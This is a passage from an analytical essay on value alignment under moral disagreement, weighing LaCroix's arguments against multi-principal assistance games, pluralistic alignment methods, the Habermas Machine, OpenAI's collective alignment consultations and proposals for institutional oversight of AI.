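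LaCroix objects that the Moral Machine data record what people say they want a car to do, which implies nothing about what it ought to do. LaCroix and Luccioni call this a value alignment problem in its own right, in which survey answers are the proxy and moral facts are the target. He adds that a moral dilemma has no right answer by design. Philosophers change the details of a dilemma to see which changes shift our intuitions, and he thinks it is a category mistake to use a dilemma as a test that a machine can pass.

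This is a good reason to distrust a manufacturer who advertises a car as ethical because it agrees with the survey. It is a weaker objection to Noothigattu and colleagues, who turn to voting because nobody has a formal statement of the correct principles. A car whose brakes have failed must do something even if the dilemma has no right answer, and a vote could be a fair way to decide even if the majority has no special insight into morality. LaCroix grants that social acceptability may be the closest thing to measure for someone who denies that there are moral facts, but he objects that researchers often present it as something more.

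A more serious difficulty is that, as LaCroix notes, the data over-represent people in countries with easy internet access. The site's original purpose was also to find out how people think about such cases, so its players were answering a survey and had not been asked to make rules for cars.

### Assistance games with several humans

In the assistance game with one human, the robot has only one person's preferences to learn. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended it to *N* humans, each with a private reward function *R*ₕ that the robot has to infer from behaviour. The robot then maximises a social welfare function *W*, which turns the *N* rewards into one. They mention two standard candidates, the sum and the minimum:

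*W* = *R*₁ + … + *R*_N

*W* = min(*R*₁, …, *R*_N)

B wins in the policy example by either the sum or the minimum of the ratings, since it has the highest total and nobody rates it below 0.9. But if everyone rated B at 0.5, A would win on the sum, by 60 to 50, while B would still win on the minimum.

The plain sum is a weighted sum, *W* = *w*₁*R*₁ + … + *w*_N*R*_N, in which every person has the same weight. With the original ratings the weights matter little, because A overtakes B only if each of the sixty counts for more than six times as much as each of the forty. The weights matter much more if B is rated 0.5, because C then wins if each of the forty counts for more than one and a half times as much as each of the sixty.

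Fickinger and colleagues use the plain sum, and in part of their analysis they assume that each person's rewards add up to the same total. This assumption in effect sets the weights, though it looks neutral, because someone with a trivial stake in the decision gets the same total as someone whose livelihood depends on it. The mathematics of the game cannot show whether that is right. Fickinger and colleagues also suppose that the system's designers want to maximise *W*, which leaves open who should choose *W*. If the designers choose it, then in LaCroix's terms some of the shareholders decide how much everybody else counts.

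Having several humans also removes the main advantage of the original game, which is that the human gains by revealing her preferences. If the sixty behave as though B were worthless to them, its mean rating falls to 0.36 and A wins. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that this problem is general. When more than two outcomes are possible, people will sometimes need to consider what the others will do under any deterministic rule, unless the rule lets a single person decide.

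A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), proposes a partial remedy in which the AI learns from actions that have consequences for the people who perform them. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments would have had consequences for them. For a vote by three people on three options, they calculate that giving each voter a direct payoff from their own choice cuts the share of preferences open to strategic voting from a third to a ninth. This makes people more honest about what they want, but it does not determine how to weight their preferences.

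### Keeping disagreement visible

Other methods try to avoid merging people's views, or at least to show where they diverge. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores, where a wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tested it on data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. On prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Judging responses by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This approach also protects minorities, since a response that one group detests scores badly even if everyone else likes it.

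LaCroix points to jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. It models several evaluators and keeps their judgements separate instead of averaging them. A jury of ten that mirrored the hundred people would split six to four between A and C, and a developer could see the split. But the developer would still need to decide who sits on the jury and what to do when its members disagree.

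Pluralistic alignment is research on systems that represent differing values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three kinds, which Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents all the reasonable views on a question. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.) Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts a particular perspective when the context or the user calls for it. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer about as often as the population would.

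If asked which policy is best, an Overton model would explain the case for each one. A steerable model would recommend A to one of the sixty and C to one of the forty. A distributional model would recommend A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. The steerable and distributional models represent people's disagreement faithfully, but neither would ever recommend B, the one policy that everybody could accept.

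Overton pluralism has become easier to build. An earlier system combined a language model with separate models for different communities and another to summarise their views, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives. Testing whether a model applies a group's values is harder. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined how well language models follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, the models' decisions were about equally accurate even though their reasoning differed greatly in how closely it followed the organisation's policy. A model can therefore give a group's answers without applying its values, and may depart from them when a new kind of case comes up.

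Combining conflicting values also raises the question of whose values count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whose judgements define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. For example, a model could closely match a city's opinions on policing and still misrepresent the residents of North.

These methods suit a chatbot, which can describe three policies or give different people different answers, but a policing program cannot send the same patrol to two districts at once. Steerable pluralism also helps only the people who steer a system, not those who are affected by it but never use it.

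LaCroix accepts that, despite technical obstacles, developers can in principle combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement and represent minority views. But he argues that they want products that are consistent, usable and easy to scale, which gives them an incentive to favor a single coherent pattern of responses unless an institution commits itself to pluralism. He offers no data for this claim, which seems truer of some kinds of pluralism than others. A company has a clear commercial reason to sell a model that adapts to each customer, but much less reason to build one that gives weight to people who aren't customers.

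LaCroix proposes no aggregation rule of his own. His account gives no reason to prefer a policy that is fully aligned for sixty people and badly misaligned for forty over one that is slightly misaligned for all hundred, or the reverse. The 2026 paper offers no new technical methods. In Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025), he says his book likewise does not focus on which values AI systems should reflect or how to encode them. The remedies Nyrup finds in the book are democratic, participatory and regulatory.

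## Settling disagreement through institutions

LaCroix looks to institutions because he thinks developers cannot settle, at the design stage, whom a system should serve. They design for a fixed objective, a stable environment and a particular set of people. These all change once the system is in use, so he expects every design to fail eventually. He also expects alignment to get harder as AI develops.

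### The scaling hypothesis

LaCroix calls this second expectation the scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI. He argues that alignment becomes harder as models become more general, as companies deploy them more widely, and as they affect more kinds of people. Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions about train times, then starts giving medical advice as well. Wrong answers now do more harm, and users are less able to spot them. If the company takes the chatbot to a second country, different rules apply to, say, parents' access to a teenager's medical records. Once parents and teenagers both rely on it, no setting will please everyone. LaCroix adds that only a few organisations have the expertise and computing power to study the largest models, so everyone else finds it harder to challenge them.

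LaCroix uses AlphaFold, the protein program, as a contrast case. He attributes its success partly to its narrow task and the small number of people with a direct stake in it. He predicts that the more a system resembles a general-purpose chatbot rather than AlphaFold, the less its difficulties will come from engineering and the more they will come from opacity and conflicts between people.

But AlphaFold differs from a chatbot in all these respects at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them matters. The American system for allocating donated kidneys helps separate them. Its task is about as narrow as AlphaFold's, since it only ranks patients for an organ. Yet *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on AI in public debate, recounts objections from the early 2000s that the system might be unfair to older patients and ignore medical urgency. A calculator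 app, by contrast, can have hundreds of millions of users who all want the same thing from it. The degree of conflict over a system's output seems to matter more than its generality or reach, although general and widely used systems will usually provoke more conflict.

Generality can also make alignment easier. A language model can act on the instruction "do not treat arrests as a measure of crime", but a narrow program that learns from arrest records cannot process it. LaCroix presents his hypothesis as a claim about structure, not a theorem, so it could still hold as a tendency with exceptions.

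### Evidence without a scale

The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with LaCroix's claim that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment when the objective is complex. To know that a chatbot is harder to align than AlphaFold, one has to compare how well aligned the two are. LaCroix could reply that the hypothesis is about difficulty and not degree, but judging difficulty still requires measuring how much alignment a given amount of work achieves.

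A weaker kind of measurement would solve the problem. A doctor can tell that a patient is sicker than last week without having a number for health. Similarly, researchers could keep a model fixed and compare how often people from one country and people from twenty countries reject its answers as unacceptable. If the rejection rate were no higher with twenty countries, the hypothesis would lose some support. The results would be evidence even though they would not add up to a total score for alignment.

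Imperfect measures can be good enough for such comparisons. LaCroix and Luccioni report that an average of 3.3% of labels are wrong in some of the most common machine learning datasets, even where the task has clear right answers. Errors on that scale make it hard to choose between models that score 96% and 97%, but not between models that score 60% and 90%.

LaCroix's better argument, for which he cites Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli, is that benchmarks shape what researchers count as progress. When one type of model does well on a popular benchmark, researchers optimise that type further, and alternatives fall behind. This is a good reason not to make any single alignment score the industry's goal. It also weakens his claim that a good measure could serve as a better proxy. For example, a survey of crime victims is a useful check on a policing program partly because nobody trains the program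 to match it.

### How much risk to accept

If measurement cannot show that a system is ready, someone still has to decide whether to release it. LaCroix approaches this decision through inductive risk, an idea from the philosophy of science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist deciding whether to accept one has to judge how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should demand stronger evidence that a food additive is safe than that it improves the taste. Similarly, LaCroix wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides.

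Suppose that the vendor of the policing program and the residents of North agree that there is a 10% chance that the program will send patrols to the wrong places. The vendor gains 1 unit if the program works and loses 2 if it fails. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so it favours deployment. The residents also gain 1 if the program works, but they lose 20 if it fails, because they would face years of needless arrests. Their expected result is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so they oppose deployment. The vendor should accept any chance of failure below one in three, but the residents should accept only one below one in twenty-one.

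Inductive risk therefore explains why people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about whether a system is aligned enough, but it doesn't determine whose threshold the city should use. Adding the two results gives −0.4, which counts against deployment, but if the vendor's interests count double, the total is 0.3. The method also needs rough estimates of how likely and how serious a failure would be, so it works only if LaCroix's claim about measurement is too sweeping.

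### Institutions for each axis

LaCroix wants institutions to make these decisions, with different institutions for each of his axes. On the objectives axis, institutions decide which goals a system may pursue and within what limits. His examples are companies' internal safety boards, regulators, standards bodies and liability law. A regulator could forbid policing programs from using arrests to measure crime, and a court could make the vendor pay for the harm a bad proxy causes.

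LaCroix lists transparency rules, audits, interpretability standards, incident reporting and independent evaluators on the information axis. These spread knowledge that developers would otherwise keep to themselves. An auditor could compare the program's map of crime with the survey of victims and publish the differences.

Institutions on the principals axis determine whose interests are authoritative when someone has to lose. LaCroix names public consultation, stakeholder representation, collective feedback, democratic oversight and participatory design. He does not rank them, though they give people very different amounts of power. In a consultation, the residents of North can comment on a plan, but the police can ignore their comments. A seat on the program's oversight board gives them a vote, perhaps one of ten. Participatory design lets them help choose what the program will predict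 before the city spends any money on it. LaCroix also says that a system's behaviour depends on who has the authority to contest its deployment. Residents with that authority could stop a program that was already running.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts lawmaking, which in democracies is at least meant to be open to the public, with current alignment techniques, which with few exceptions allow no meaningful public participation. Many leading reward models, which shape how widely used systems behave, are also not publicly available.

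*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* prioritizes people's power to contest an AI system's decisions over giving them a role in its training. It argues that people usually have good reason to accept the decisions of an unelected official, such as one in public health, because democratic institutions oversee her and because she can justify her decisions, which lets people challenge them. This approach would suit a resident who wants to know why patrols keep coming to her street. But it depends on someone being able to explain the program's choices, so it also needs the institutions of the information axis, and an appeal usually comes after the harm has begun.

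The kidney system shows what earlier participation can achieve. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in public consultations, and after many rounds of feedback the designers produced a new formula that weighs ten variables. Medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised it. But the process took 20 years, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to govern chatbots this way, because a company may replace its model several times a year.

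### Agreeing on a procedure

People may not need to agree on values if they can agree on a fair way to choose principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) defend this view in *A Matter of Principle?*, building on the search for fair principles that Gabriel (2020) proposed in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. They criticise two popular targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that both give too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties in many different settings, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's operation to the people it influences. They propose aligning systems with principles produced by fair processes instead. For example, residents who opposed extra patrols might accept them after a hearing that took their objections seriously, even if they still thought the decision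 was wrong.

LaCroix replies that agreeing on a procedure doesn't resolve problems on the other axes. A citizens' assembly could fairly decide that police should patrol where crime occurs, but the vendor would still have only arrest records to train the program on, and the assembly's members still couldn't inspect it. He is right, but this weakens Gabriel and Keeling's position less than he suggests. Their fair process sets the target for alignment, so a program that misses the target because of bad data is misaligned by their standard too.

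LaCroix also doubts that real procedures can be completely legitimate, because people with more power, expertise or information will have more influence over them. He therefore treats fair procedures as one mechanism on the principals axis, not a replacement for his framework. But the same inequalities would distort the consultations and oversight bodies he recommends. He can answer that he never promised full legitimacy, only institutions that keep correcting their mistakes. Gabriel and Keeling could say much the same of a process that is fair enough, and the two positions would then be similar.

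### Who takes part, and with what weight

Both positions need an account of who takes part, and LaCroix doesn't provide one. If a panel decides who has a say over the policing program, someone has to choose the panel, and people can dispute that choice in the same way. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

Existing law offers a practical way to stop the regress. A city council already has rules about who may vote and which decisions it may take, so nobody needs to define a new public for each AI system. But these rules still exclude residents without a vote and people elsewhere, such as the child in Nyrup's mine.

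Deciding how much weight each person's claim should get is a further difficulty. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that starts from Gabriel's work, uses the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness to argue that a procedure should respect claims in proportion to their strength. It recommends some randomness in algorithmic decisions. Suppose two streets both want the only night patrol, and one has a claim three times as strong as the other's. If the patrol always goes to the street with the stronger claim, the other gets nothing. A weighted lottery would give the other street the patrol one night in four. This is an attractive answer if everyone agrees on how strong the claims are, but the residents and the vendor are unlikely to agree, so someone again needs the authority to judge.

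### The Habermas Machine

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm needs more than one person's reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that he wanted actual discussion with the people affected, while some AI researchers would settle for predicting their objections. The Habermas Machine, a system of language models that helps groups find common ground, uses some discussion and some prediction.

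Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on political and social questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion. One model drafted several possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the most successful drafts. The members then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used the criticisms to produce revised drafts for a second vote. A round on one question took about 15 minutes.

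The 5,734 participants in Tessler and colleagues' study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups disagreed less after using the machine, but not after discussions without a mediator. The results were similar in a citizens' assembly demographically representative of the United Kingdom. Since 56% is only slightly more than half, the machine's greater advantage may be speed. It writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes.

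In the trial, the machine's first statements also reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them. After the round of criticism, its statements gave minority views more weight than that. Some people would welcome this as protection for minorities, but the participants had not voted for it.

Whoever sets up the machine also decides how much a minority's objection counts, by choosing the election rule. The machine used the Schulze method, under which an option that beats every other option head to head always wins. In the earlier example of three policies, A would win. Researchers had tried other rules in a predecessor, including one based only on the most dissatisfied member, under which B would win. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* adds that the machine's predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English,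 which would amount to miscounting their votes.

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. Council members may keep a bargain because they have to face one another next month, and a well-worded statement does not create such a tie. The groups in the experiment also had no power over the policies they discussed, so it cannot show how people would behave if a law depended on the outcome.

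### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI has tried consulting people about the Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, which affects its products. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and compared the results.

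People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The comparison is a partial measure of alignment, which LaCroix's argument seems to rule out, and it has the weaknesses he would predict. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The 80% agreement may therefore partly reflect preferences the model had already learned rather than the document's rules.

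To turn disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI used both an automated process and a researcher who read the responses as a whole. The researcher inferred that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated process missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy, product plans and practical constraints, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. It was least likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules.

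OpenAI kept the final decision. It also chose the prompts, recruited only people who could read English, and did not check with participants that the proposed changes matched what they had meant. In LaCroix's terms, participants were consulted but had no power to contest OpenAI's decisions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* nevertheless cites the exercise as one of the few cases of public participation. There are arguments for OpenAI's caution, since participants judged single conversations and had no reason to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone run a mass propaganda campaign. But the company could have explained that risk to them and asked again.

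In CoVal, a follow-up published in January 2026, OpenAI looked for the values behind the rankings. Participants rated six criteria for a good response from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. Unlike the rankings, these ratings show how strongly people feel, but they bring back the problem of comparing one person's ratings with another's. Participants did not see the criteria that others had added, so one person's concern could not win support from the rest. In March 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms that help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That is a large claim, since the company can decline any proposal.

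### Changing AI and institutions together

An institution can also have the wrong goals. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), including Gabriel and Tessler, argue that developers should align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. In their main example, a person wants meaningful connection with others. A recommendation system records this as engagement, the company counts it as daily active users, and in the market it becomes quarterly revenue. Each step uses a proxy for the one before, so a regulator or company board that looks only at the later figures will miss what the person wanted.

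Edelman and colleagues agree with LaCroix that serving an operator's intentions is not enough, but they are more confident in better representations of value. They propose "thick" models, which would record why people want something and distinguish lasting values from impulses, addictions and social pressure. Such models might also help institutions respond faster, since democratic feedback and regulation can take years or decades. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

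The proposal by Edelman and colleagues would help more with LaCroix's objectives axis than with his principals axis. They want to restrict what can count as a value but leave open which values people should hold. Someone who scrolls for four hours every evening may insist that she values scrolling, and a company or regulator would have to decide whether to believe her.
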